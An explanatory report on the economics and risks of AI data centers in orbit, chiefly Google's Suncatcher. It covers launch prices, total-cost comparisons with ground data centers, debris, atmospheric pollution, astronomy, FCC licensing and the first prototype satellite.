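SpaceX is the main optimist. It told investors that Starship is critical to cutting the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* (2026), a report on the documents for its stock-market listing. That would reduce the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. However, this is SpaceX's cost, not the price it would charge, and New Space Economy points out that the filing gives no verified cost per kilogram for Starship. The better argument for an early date is that cost falls steeply with the first few reuses. If SpaceX can fly each ship ten times and carry 200 tonnes, it could afford to charge $200 per kilogram well before it has launched 370,000 tonnes.

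Farrar objects that SpaceX may not get that far. Without full reuse, he expects Starship to cost not much less than Falcon 9 and to fly only as often as the factory can supply new upper stages. He is also not sure that the rocket will carry 100 tonnes. The catch in November partly answers him by showing that SpaceX can bring a ship back, but the cost of preparing one to fly again is unknown. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports that SpaceX warned investors that a failure or delay in developing Starship would limit the company's growth.

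Lower launch prices also depend on having enough cargo to launch. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider sustained growth unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX launch large constellations, and they suggest AI satellites as one source of demand. This is somewhat circular, because AI satellites make economic sense only at low launch prices, which in turn depend on launching the satellites. If satellites like Google's example made up the whole 370,000 tonnes, there would be about 640,000 of them, with a combined 18 gigawatts of power. Their owners would pay an average of about $295 per kilogram along the curve, or $110 billion in total. At a learning rate of 18%, the total would be about $240 billion. Large technology companies could afford either sum over a decade, but the first buyers would pay far more per kilogram than the last.

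Launch prices could also stay high after SpaceX's costs fall. SpaceX plans to launch its own AI data centers, so Google would be buying launches from a competitor. If each rocket flew ten times with a 100-tonne payload, SpaceX could launch its own satellites for about $120 per kilogram and charge Google $480. Unless another company offers a comparable rocket, SpaceX has little reason to charge less.

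## Total cost compared with data centers on Earth

A launch price covers only transport to orbit. To judge whether launch could become affordable, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare its cost with that of electricity for data centers on Earth, an expense that satellites avoid.

### The launched power price

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide the cost of launching a satellite by its power and its years of service, and call the result the launched power price:

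launched power price = (m/P) × (p/t)

Here m is the satellite's mass, P the power its panels generate, p the launch price per kilogram, and t its lifespan in years. The Starlink v2 mini generates 28 kilowatts and has a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt costs a little over $4,000, or about $810 per year over the satellite's five-year lifespan.

| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt | Lifespan | Price per kW per year at $3,600/kg | Price per kW per year at $200/kg |
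|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 20 kg | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 430 kg | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

OneWeb and Iridium satellites relay signals with very little power for their weight, so their high prices say little about a computing satellite.

Electricity for AI data centers in the United States costs 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overhead add 9 to 40% to the electricity the computers use. Powering one kilowatt of computers for a year therefore costs about $570 to $3,000. Launching the best satellite would cost an amount near the lower end of this range, per kilowatt per year, if launch prices were $200 per kilogram, and would still fall within the range at $300. At today's launch price, it would cost about five times the top of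 the range.

A company planning a large data center would look for cheap power, so the lower end of the range of power costs on Earth matters more. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center spends $600 million a year on energy, or $600 per kilowatt each year. Launching a Starlink satellite would have to cost less than about $150 per kilogram to match that.

### Launch alone against electricity alone

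The price of electricity on Earth pays for power stations, fuel and the grid. The launched power price pays for carrying solar panels to orbit, but not for buying them. Both sides of the comparison leave out large costs:

- **In orbit:** building the satellites, with their panels, radiators and shielding; spare chips; ground stations; insurance; and staff to operate the fleet. The operator has to buy new satellites every five years, and the launched power price includes only the repeated launches.
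- **On Earth:** the building, cooling plant, electrical equipment, backup generators, land, grid connection and staff, as well as the income a company loses while it waits for power.

Google's researchers exclude buildings because they are a separate cost from power, and chips because both kinds of data center need them. Excluding buildings favors Earth, because the satellite's launch cost already includes the weight of the parts that do the same job, such as its frame and radiators. According to New Space Economy, the property company JLL forecasts that a data center's shell and core (the building and its basic systems) will cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, before land. Spread over 20 years, that is $565 per kilowatt per year, almost as much as cheap electricity.

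Two other choices make orbit look cheaper. The ground figure includes overhead, while the orbital figure counts all the power the panels generate, including some that never reaches the chips. At 31 kilograms per delivered kilowatt, the Starlink's price rises from $810 to $1,240. The comparison also leaves out interest, although the operator pays for a launch in advance and for electricity as it is used. At 8% annual interest, repaying the launch over five years takes 25% of the sum each year instead of 20%, which raises the price to about $1,550. That is still within the range for American electricity, but more than two and a half times van Berkel's figure.

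### Is Starlink a fair stand-in?

A Starlink carries antennas that a computing satellite wouldn't need, and larger batteries because it usually crosses the Earth's shadow on every orbit. But a computing satellite needs shielding and larger radiators. The Starlink stores part of its panels' output for use in the shadow, so it never has to shed the full 28 kilowatts as heat. Van Berkel assumed 40 kilowatts and judged from images that the Starlink's radiators are two to three times too small to shed that much, even at 97°C, which is too hot for the coolant of AI chips. Google's lower power estimate explains only part of that shortfall.

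Turyshev estimates the mass of a computing satellite by adding up its parts. For each kilowatt delivered to the chips, he allows 17 kilograms for solar panels, 12.5 for radiators, and 5 to 30 for everything else. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the total of 34 to 59 kilograms gives a launched power price of roughly $1,400 to $2,400 per kilowatt per year.

The integrated panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose would weigh less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a ratio that Elon Musk has also used for SpaceX's plans. At that ratio, the launch price would fall to $400 per kilowatt per year, below the cheapest electricity in Google's comparison, but nobody has built such a satellite. A Starlink satellite is a reasonable stand-in for a conventional satellite, though somewhat light.

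### Adding the cost of construction

Written out in full, Turyshev's condition for competing with Earth is

(L + B) m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt of power delivered to the chips. C_link and C_ops are the costs of ground links and operations per kilowatt. C_terr is the cost of a ground data center without its chips, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.

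His limit of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together assumes no spending on links or operations. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram. One optical ground station costs $5 million to $50 million, so a dedicated network would be too expensive for a small cluster. Four stations at $20 million each, serving only one megawatt, would cost $80,000 per kilowatt.

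Failures reduce the allowance further. The infrastructure cost of each unit of computing over five years rises by 27% if a tenth of the satellites fail each year, and by 58% if a fifth do.

*The $200/kg Threshold* finds a smaller gap for a satellite of similar weight. Launch would cost $8.28 million per megawatt and the spacecraft another $8 million, compared with $10 million to $14 million for the shell and core of a typical data center on Earth. But at that price, the spacecraft would cost less than $200 per kilogram to build, while an airliner, which factories already produce in large numbers, costs roughly $1,000 per kilogram.

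Comparing purchase prices favors orbit because a building on the ground can house several generations of chips, while a satellite is discarded with its first. The comparison also leaves out electricity, which favors Earth. A fair comparison has to use yearly costs for both.

### Independent estimates

Several groups have tried to compare the total cost of data centers in orbit and on Earth. The European Space Policy Institute published a cost model by the Technical University of Munich in *Data Centres in Space* (2025). Forethought modeled five-year costs at three launch prices. Boston Consulting Group's *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026) calculates costs over 20 years. The consulting firm Bain & Company compared costs per kilowatt. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives an analyst's estimate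 that excludes the cost of chips.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Cost of orbit compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| ESPI, many satellites | 1 GW from 6,700 satellites of 150 kW | Capital cost double, operating cost more than triple |
| ESPI, large stations | 1 GW from 96 stations of 10 MW; much cheaper launch; computers last at least 3 years | Similar capital cost, possibly lower operating cost |
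| Forethought, conservative | 1 GW for 5 years; launch at $250/kg | 28% higher |
| Forethought, median | Launch at $100/kg; mass 17% lower than on Earth | 7% lower |
| Forethought, optimistic | Launch at $50/kg; mass 54% lower than on Earth | 19% lower |
| Bain & Company | 100 MW; launch at about $600/kg | About 50% higher |
| The Futurum Group | Current costs, without chips | $75 per watt against $17 |
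| Elbert and colleagues, today | 20 years; launch at about $1,500/kg | 2.5 to 3 times as high |
| Elbert and colleagues, in 5 to 10 years | Launch 67% cheaper; satellites half as heavy; failure rate of 10 to 30% | 1.5 to 1.8 times as high |
| Elbert and colleagues, full Starship economics | Larger satellites; failure rate of 5 to 10% | 1.1 to 1.2 times as high |

None of these estimates shows data centers in orbit costing less than those on Earth at present launch prices. *Deep Tech to Space* also concludes that space data centers are not yet competitive, and leaves a full comparison of costs and revenue to later work.

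The estimates of today's cost gap that assume cheap launches are probably too low. Bain assumes $600 per kilogram, which would make a full Falcon 9 flight cost about $14 million, half of what longyield estimates it costs SpaceX. Elbert and colleagues assume $1,500 per kilogram, well under half of Google's figure for the current price.

Forethought and Boston Consulting Group disagree most about failures. Forethought assumes that 9% of computing power is lost each year and that an operator on Earth would buy the same number of replacement chips. It therefore counts only the panels, radiators and launches wasted on failed chips as an extra cost of orbit, which adds 38% to those costs. In Boston Consulting Group's model, one failure may retire an entire satellite. Its orbital total is $660 million to $750 million per megawatt. Chips make up about half of that, or roughly $330 million to $375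 million, which is more than the $230 million to $300 million for an entire data center on Earth, including its chips. Launch makes up only a fifth of the orbital total, so orbit would still be about twice as expensive if launches were free.

Elbert and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at their failure rates. They write that unprotected electronics in low Earth orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days, which is hard to reconcile with Google's beam test, where no chip failed permanently from a dose far larger than it would absorb in five years. Their estimate of the present-day premium may therefore be too high, even though they assume cheap launches. Forethought's estimate of the cost in orbit is probably too low, because it assumes inexpensive satellite hardware and no losses from radiation errors.

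ESPI's result is unfavorable to Google's design, because large stations did much better than separate satellites like Google's. The satellites ESPI considered are also over five times as powerful as Google's example. Providing the same total power with smaller satellites would cost more, because it would take more sets of steering, thrusters and communications equipment.

### A one-megawatt cluster

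The following example compares the yearly cost of a cluster in orbit with that of a data center on Earth. The cluster delivers one megawatt to its chips and weighs 40 tonnes, in line with Turyshev's estimates. Launch costs $200 per kilogram, and building the satellites costs $500 per kilogram, about half an airliner's price per kilogram. Another $2 million covers insurance, operations and a share of a ground network. The satellites last five years, and 5% of the chips fail each year.

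The ground data center costs $15 million to build, slightly more than a typical shell and core, to allow for land and a grid connection. It lasts 20 years. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 15% overhead. Staff, maintenance and taxes cost $300,000 a year, in line with van Berkel's estimates. Both in orbit and on the ground, chips and servers cost $25.6 million, as in Forethought's model, and last five years. The cost of capital is 8% a year.

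| Yearly cost per megawatt | In orbit | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Launch | $2.0 million | none |
| Satellites or building | $5.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Ground links, insurance and operations | $0.5 million | none |
| Panels and radiators idled by failed chips | $1.0 million | none |
| Electricity | none | $0.8 million |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | none | $0.3 million |
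| Total | $14.9 million | $9.0 million |

At Google's target launch price, a data center in orbit would cost 65% more than one on Earth. It would still cost 40% more if launches were free, and more than five times as much at the Falcon 9 price of $3,360 per kilogram. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Extra cost of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass per kilowatt | 10 to 59 kg | −1% to 106% |
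| Building the satellites | $200 to $1,000/kg | 27% to 127% |
| Launch price | $50 to $480/kg | 46% to 100% |
| Building the ground data center | $40 million to $10 million | 29% to 75% |
| Electricity on Earth | $3,000 to $570 per kW per year | 33% to 69% |
| Chips that fail each year | 2.7% to 9% | 60% to 74% |

Mass has the largest effect on total cost because it multiplies the costs of both launch and construction. A satellite as light as the one Gaalema and colleagues propose would match data centers on Earth on cost if it cost no more per kilogram to build. That is doubtful because very light hardware usually costs more per kilogram. Construction cost has the second-largest effect, close to that of mass, and is the least certain input because no company has mass-produced satellites for AI computing.

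To break even at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together would have to cost about $180 per kilogram. That is below the bottom of Turyshev's range, mainly because in this example the satellites are replaced every five years and the building every 20. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, the break-even cost would be about $365 per kilogram.

Forethought's results are more favorable to orbit. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, an orbital data center would cost about 17% more than one on Earth, based on a straight line between Forethought's estimates for $250 and $100. The example gives a similar figure, 27%, if the satellites cost $200 per kilogram to build, so most of the disagreement is about whether factories can make satellites that cheaply.

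### How much cheap power can save

In the example, chips and servers account for 71% of the ground data center's cost and electricity for 9%, so free electricity would cut the total by less than a tenth. By Forethought's figures, a grid-connected gigawatt costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips. Even if everything except the chips were free in orbit, the saving would be 32%.

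Van Berkel gives chips a smaller share, 35 to 40% of construction costs, because he expects electrical equipment, cooling and buildings to cost more. He still estimates that five years of power would cost only $3 billion, less than a tenth of the $35 billion to $60 billion needed to build the data center.

Expensive chips also make idle time costly. In the example, pausing during eclipses loses 4% of computing time, worth about $600,000 a year, or three-quarters of the ground data center's electricity bill. Losing 10% to eclipses and radiation errors would cost $1.7 million a year, twice the electricity bill.

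The Futurum Group argues that rising chip prices make orbit more competitive. Nvidia's guidance for its next systems points toward a total cost of $100 per watt on Earth, which would make the extra cost of satellites a smaller share of the total. If chips and servers in the example cost $80 million instead of $25.6 million, orbit would be only 26% more expensive. But the difference would still be $5.9 million a year, and every idle or broken chip would waste more money.

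### The case for speed

Some supporters argue that companies would pay extra to put data centers in orbit because they can't get power on Earth soon enough. According to Forethought, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States. One industry tracker estimated in mid-2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects. Turyshev calculates from government-backed projections that the average power demand of American data centers will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year from 2023 to 2028. A satellite needs no grid connection, and an operator can repeat the same design without negotiating with a new town each time.

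Data centers on Earth can also avoid the grid by generating their own power. Musk's company xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 122 days, using gas turbines on the site. In Forethought's model, a one-gigawatt data center powered by its own solar panels, with batteries and gas as backup, costs $36.8 billion over five years, slightly less than one on the grid. One that uses only solar panels and batteries costs $42.5 billion. The same capacity in orbit would cost slightly more, about $44 billion, at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, based on linear interpolation between Forethought's estimates. Gas turbines have a backlog of several years, so data centers that use only solar panels and batteries may be quicker to expand.

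Forethought also compares the cost of power supplies alone and finds that solar panels in orbit break even with a ground system of solar, batteries and gas at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. This calculation assigns the ground system's entire cost to its first five years, although solar panels commonly last 25. The total-cost model spreads the cost of ground construction over 20 years, and its break-even launch price is closer to $100 per kilogram.

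Current launch capacity would also make it slow to build data centers in orbit. Bain estimates that launching one gigawatt in a year would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights. At that rate, the 165 Falcon rockets SpaceX launched in 2025 could have carried about 165 megawatts, enough for a single large data center. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship makes 1,095 flights in 2031 and puts about 4 gigawatts in orbit, roughly what American data centers need each year at the low end of Turyshev's range. In the fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030, but this requires rapid reuse by 2027 and more than 10,000 launches in a single year.

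Forethought expects that by the time rockets can fly that often, the supply of chips will be a tighter limit than launches. A company short of chips gains little from extra power and has a strong reason to keep its chips where technicians can repair them.

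## Debris, pollution, astronomy and licensing

The cost comparisons leave out the debris, upper-atmosphere pollution and lights in the night sky that a large fleet of satellites would impose on everyone else. In November 2026, American regulators approved the first very large orbital data center without ruling on the pollution or the lights.

### A crowded orbit

Sun-synchronous orbits were busy before anyone proposed data centers there. Earth-imaging satellites use them because the lighting at a given place is similar in every picture. Akhavan-Tafti (2025), in *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, calls sun-synchronous orbit the most congested highway in low Earth orbit. All sun-synchronous orbits pass close to the poles, so satellites in different planes cross one another's paths there. An imaging satellite on a common mid-morning schedule would cross Google's dawn-dusk plane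 at about 8 kilometers per second.

The number of working spacecraft rose from around 10,000 in 2024 to about 16,000 in mid-2026 (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). The US Space Force tracks more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball. Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist at the University of Michigan, says these make up less than 1% of the objects that could destroy a satellite.

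Several companies now want to use the same orbits. Christensen and Shi (2026) compiled the companies' plans in *To ODC or not to ODC* for the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. The entry for Google is the example cluster from Google's own paper.

| Company | Satellites planned | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km, sun-synchronous or inclined 30 degrees |
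| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km, partly dawn-dusk |
| Google and Planet | 81 | about 650 km, dawn-dusk |

At any one altitude, the dawn-dusk orbit is little more than a single ring. At an altitude of 650 kilometers, the ring is about 44,000 kilometers around. With one of Google's clusters every 10 kilometers, it would hold about 360,000 satellites and generate 10 gigawatts. Google's researchers say the dawn-dusk band could fit terawatts of capacity, which would require at least a hundred such rings. Stacked 5 kilometers apart, a hundred rings would fill 500 kilometers of altitude and leave little room for other operators.

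Operators would also have to agree on a direction of travel, because a dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator northward at either dawn or dusk. Two satellites traveling in opposite directions at the same altitude would meet almost head-on, at 15 kilometers per second.

### A strike on one satellite

Akhavan-Tafti warns that an impact could knock one satellite into its neighbors and start a cascade that destroys the whole cluster. The likelihood depends on the size of the object that hits the satellite.

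An aluminum ball 1 centimeter across weighs 1.4 grams. At 10 kilometers per second, it carries as much energy as a small car at 40 kilometers per hour. It could disable a satellite, but it wouldn't break one apart. By a common rule of thumb, a satellite shatters when an impact delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. Shattering the 575-kilogram example satellite would take an object of about half a kilogram, which would be 7 centimeters across if it were solid aluminum. Objects of that size are hard to track. However, most of the satellite's area is thin solar panel, and the object might punch through the panel without shattering the rest.

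If the satellite did shatter, NASA's standard breakup model predicts about 31,000 pieces larger than a centimeter. They would typically fly apart at around 100 meters per second and reach the nearest neighbors in a second or two, too quickly for any satellite to move out of the way. Google's flat layout limits the number of hits, because the panels face the Sun and are mostly edge-on to their neighbors. Even so, a satellite 100 meters away could take up to 13 hits, and the other 80 satellites together could take up to about 90.

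At that speed, a one-gram piece has about the energy of an airgun pellet. It could crack solar cells or ruin a telescope, but it wouldn't shatter another satellite, so an instant chain of explosions is unlikely. The greater danger is that the hits leave several satellites without control. In the flat layout, an uncontrolled satellite drifts too close to others within hours. The pieces would also stay in orbit, where they could hit other spacecraft at much higher speeds.

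Akhavan-Tafti also estimates that Suncatcher would encounter debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number is plausible only as a count of all grains passing through the cluster's outline. The panels fill about half a percent of that outline, so a grain would hit one roughly every 15 minutes. These hits would slowly wear down the panels.

### Dodging with 81 satellites

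SpaceX (2026) reported that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026. Each of the newer satellites averaged 46 a year. They move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000.

Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham told Pultarova that each maneuver still leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. He expects Starlink to have made a million maneuvers by as early as June 2027. By his figures, the chance of at least one collision over those million maneuvers is 63%.

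Google's paper lists debris avoidance among its design considerations but gives no method for it. Akhavan-Tafti argues that the cluster would have to move as a single body. This is fairly easy with enough warning. If every satellite fires its thruster in the same direction at the same moment, the whole formation shifts and keeps its shape, and the lasers can stay connected.

To avoid an object heading for its center, the cluster has to shift by half its length, or 1 kilometer, plus a margin. A forward push makes the cluster fall behind its original position at three times the speed the push adds. Shifting 2 kilometers over 12 hours therefore takes a push of 1.5 centimeters per second and an equal one to stop the drift. With only one orbit's warning, each push must be 11 centimeters per second.

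The number of dodges is harder to predict. If tracking errors are much larger than the cluster, an object that threatens one satellite threatens all of them, and the cluster would dodge about 46 times a year at Starlink's rate. At 3 centimeters per second per dodge, that would take only 1.4 meters per second of delta-v a year. If tracking were precise enough to tell the satellites apart, each would have its own alerts, up to 3,700 a year in total. Starlink flies lower than Google's cluster would, so its rate may not apply.

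Many avoidance maneuvers are also unnecessary. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that unpredictable air drag makes collision forecasts highly inaccurate, so satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts". He wants regulators to require operators to forecast their maneuvers before getting a license. Poor data adds to the problem. SpaceX reports that some other operators share no predicted positions or contact details, and that some published paths are physically impossible.

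Satellites can't dodge debris this way if it is too small to track. Akhavan-Tafti proposes equipping them with sensors that would detect such debris and trigger a maneuver automatically. But at 10 kilometers per second, an object detected 100 kilometers away would arrive in 10 seconds, and a low-thrust electric engine could move a satellite only centimeters in that time.

### Land, water and the upper atmosphere

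Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't estimate how much land and water Suncatcher would save. A data center with evaporative cooling uses about a liter of water per kilowatt-hour, or 9 million liters a year for one megawatt. Supplying that megawatt around the clock with solar power would take roughly ten hectares of panels in a sunny desert. Suncatcher would save both land and water, but data centers on the ground can also use very little water with closed cooling systems, which need more electricity.

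Moving computers to orbit would also avoid local air pollution from data centers on Earth. Live Science reports that residents near xAI's data center in Memphis blame it for worse air and breathing problems.

The propellant cost and prices in Google's paper imply that a Starship would burn about 1,100 tonnes of methane per flight, producing 3,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 180 flights a year in the main case would emit 560,000 tonnes, about as much as 120,000 American cars emit in a year. If satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and last five years, launches would add 15 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 400 for a gas-fired power station. Propellant production and methane leaks would add to the total.

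Published estimates that cover more of the life cycle are less favorable. In 2025, researchers at Saarland University compared computing in orbit with computing on the ground, considering both a current rocket and a possible successor. Even under optimistic assumptions, they found that emissions from orbital computing were up to ten times higher, mainly because of launch and re-entry. ASCEND, a European feasibility study led by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, concluded in 2024 that orbital data centers would significantly reduce emissions only with a launcher whose life-cycle emissions were ten times lower.

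The operator has to replace the satellites every five years, and manufacturing them also causes pollution. The solar panels largely make up for their short lives by collecting energy several times faster than panels on the ground, but making the radiators, frames and thrusters adds to the pollution.

Carbon dioxide is only part of a rocket's effect on the climate. Soot released in the stratosphere stays there for years and warms the planet hundreds of times more per gram than soot released near the ground. Methane engines should produce less soot than Falcon 9's kerosene engines, but nobody has established how much soot Starship releases at high altitude.

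At the end of their lives, the satellites burn up and leave metal in the upper atmosphere. Researchers at the University of Southern California calculated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide particles, which may help chlorine destroy ozone. In Google's main case, about 64,000 satellites of the example's size would launch each year, and eventually as many would burn up each year. Scaling the 2024 estimate by mass gives 4,400 tonnes of particles a year, 12 times what the same researchers projected for planned internet constellations. The effect on ozone is uncertain, and Christensen and Shi say the combined effects of re-entries on this scale are not yet fully understood.

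Some satellite parts might also reach the ground. American rules generally limit the chance that a re-entering satellite injures someone to 1 in 10,000. If 64,000 satellites a year each posed that much risk, they would cause about six casualties annually. SpaceX says its Starlink satellites pose no calculable risk and steers them toward unpopulated regions. Google would have to do the same with satellites that carry thick aluminum shields.

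### Bright satellites and telescopes

Sunlit satellites leave bright streaks across telescope images. Astronomers have asked operators to keep them fainter than magnitude 7, slightly too dim for the naked eye. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a 64-square-meter antenna, reached magnitude 0.4. That is over 400 times brighter than the limit and comparable to the brightest stars.

The solar array on Google's example satellite is larger than that antenna, but it would face the Sun, so people on the night side of the Earth would mostly see its dark back. The satellite's body and antennas could still reflect light, and near one solstice the satellites would pass far enough over the night side for the sunlit side of the panels to be visible. The radiators would also emit infrared light at wavelengths that some telescopes observe.

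A dawn-dusk orbit also limits the hours of interference. Near the equator, a satellite at 650 kilometers would drop out of view about 100 minutes after sunset, half an hour after full darkness, and return before dawn. Above about 65 degrees of latitude, some satellites would be in view all night. Searches for asteroids that orbit close to the Sun would be affected most, because these searches must be done during twilight.

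One cluster would be a minor nuisance for astronomers. It would span about a third of the Moon's width when overhead, so all 81 satellites would often leave trails in the same exposure. Thousands of clusters would be a more serious problem, as would SpaceX's satellites. Those are 70 to 75 meters long and would fly as high as 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

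Lasers between satellites could also interfere with instruments in space. Christensen and Shi quote NASA's warning that Starcloud's laser links could spoil measurements, damage sensitive detectors and disrupt the star trackers that other spacecraft use to orient themselves.

### Who approves a data center in orbit

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country must authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. The country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so the United States would have jurisdiction over Google's satellites if it registered them. A separate convention makes launching countries liable for any damage on the ground, but for damage in orbit only if they were at fault. Fault could be hard to prove after a strike by an untracked fragment.

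In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio frequencies. The FCC also requires operators to remove satellites from low Earth orbit within five years of the end of their missions. Google could meet this rule by lowering its satellites to about 300 kilometers, where drag would soon bring them down. Lowering each satellite would take roughly 195 meters per second of delta-v, or about 4.5 kilograms of propellant. Keeping the satellites in their flat formation for their five-year life would take less than a fifth as much, assuming average solar activity.

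Countries coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequency of Suncatcher's lasers. Christensen and Shi point out that laser-based systems therefore partly fall outside this process, which was designed to prevent radio interference and may not address physical crowding. In March 2026, the Department of Commerce proposed a voluntary certification for space activities that no agency clearly covers, including orbital data centers.

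The foundation's analyses cover safety, the environment and access to orbit, but not whether laws on data or AI apply to computing in space.

### The applications of 2026

The FCC was cautious at first. In January 2026, it approved thousands more Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on 14,988 others meant for orbits above 600 kilometers, SatNews (2026) reports. On 30 January, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million data-center satellites, a system it now calls Starmind. Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space also applied. Christensen and Shi don't name Google among the applicants.

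Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) argues that rules written for single satellites fail for a system of a million. Even if 99% of the satellites left orbit as planned, 10,000 would fail to do so. In one of Google's clusters, the same success rate would leave about one dead satellite every five years. The foundation asked the FCC to authorize SpaceX's system in phases, each depending on demonstrated safety, and to study the combined effects of very large constellations. SpaceX replied that it intended to start with smaller deployments and take part in atmospheric studies.

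On 30 September, the FCC voted to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). On 25 November, it approved all one million of SpaceX's satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines keep a company from holding frequencies it doesn't use. They set a minimum pace for launches rather than a maximum, so they don't serve as the safety phases the foundation wanted.

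The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider these effects because no other licensing agency can. Grossman (2026) reports in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* that the environmental law group Earthjustice also criticized the decision.

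The decision suggests that Google could easily get a license for a single cluster, but it also permits a competitor to fill much of the orbital space that a larger Suncatcher would need.

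## What has flown and what is planned

Google has one Suncatcher satellite in orbit. It plans to launch two more in 2027 and the first large ones in 2029. A few other groups have also flown AI computers, but the planned fleets of thousands of satellites exist only in license applications and announcements.

### The first satellite

Google built the prototype with Planet, a company that operates more than 200 Earth-imaging satellites. A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched the satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026. The flight, Transporter-18, was a rideshare, which carries small satellites for many customers. Google soon made contact and found the satellite operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026).

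NPR reports that the prototype satellite is about the size of a fridge. It carries four Trillium TPUs, and its solar panels generate up to 1 kilowatt. A satellite in the paper's worked example would generate 28 times as much, and the full cluster of 81 about 2,300 times. Beals called the prototype "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space.

Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) puts the satellite at 800 kilometers, in a polar orbit that keeps it in sunlight as much as possible. That would be 150 kilometers above the 650 in Google's design. The figure needs confirmation, because Transporter missions usually release satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers, and a small electric thruster would need weeks or months to climb the rest of the way. The altitude affects how to interpret the radiation results, since a satellite meets more trapped protons at 800 kilometers than at 650,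 and fewer at 550.

### Tests before launch

Launch takes about 10 minutes and subjects the satellite to strong vibration and acceleration of up to 10 times the force of gravity (10 g). Rojas reports that individual parts such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 g. Parts can shake harder than the satellite as a whole because circuit boards and brackets flex, which amplifies the vibration. A TPU never faces such loads in a data center, and during launch its heavy heat sink pulls on the board as it shakes.

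Google's engineers shook the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch. They also exposed the hardware to heat and cold in a thermal vacuum chamber, which removes the air. Testing in air can make a cooling system seem better than it is, because the air carries away some of the heat. The proton-beam tests at Davis covered radiation. *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) described the preparations a week before launch.

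Ground tests like these mostly examine one hazard at a time, but a chip in orbit has already been through a launch and must run hot in a vacuum while particles strike it.

### Why the chips run in short bursts

Reports differ on how long the TPUs can run and why they stop. Rojas gives 15 minutes at a time and attributes the limit to heat. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, cites Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch, who reported that the satellite has only enough power to run one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. Heat and power probably both limit the run time.

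Data-center AI chips typically draw several hundred watts each, and the host computer, cooling system and radio need power too. Running four TPUs at once would therefore probably take more than the panels' 1 kilowatt. Omar Sanseviero, who works on Google's Gemma models, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests that batteries supply at least part of the power during a run and recharge afterward.

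Information Age reports that heat pipes and pumped fluid loops carry heat from the satellite's TPUs to flat radiators, and that radiators shed about 300 watts per square meter. At that rate, each kilowatt of heat would require about 3.3 square meters of radiator.

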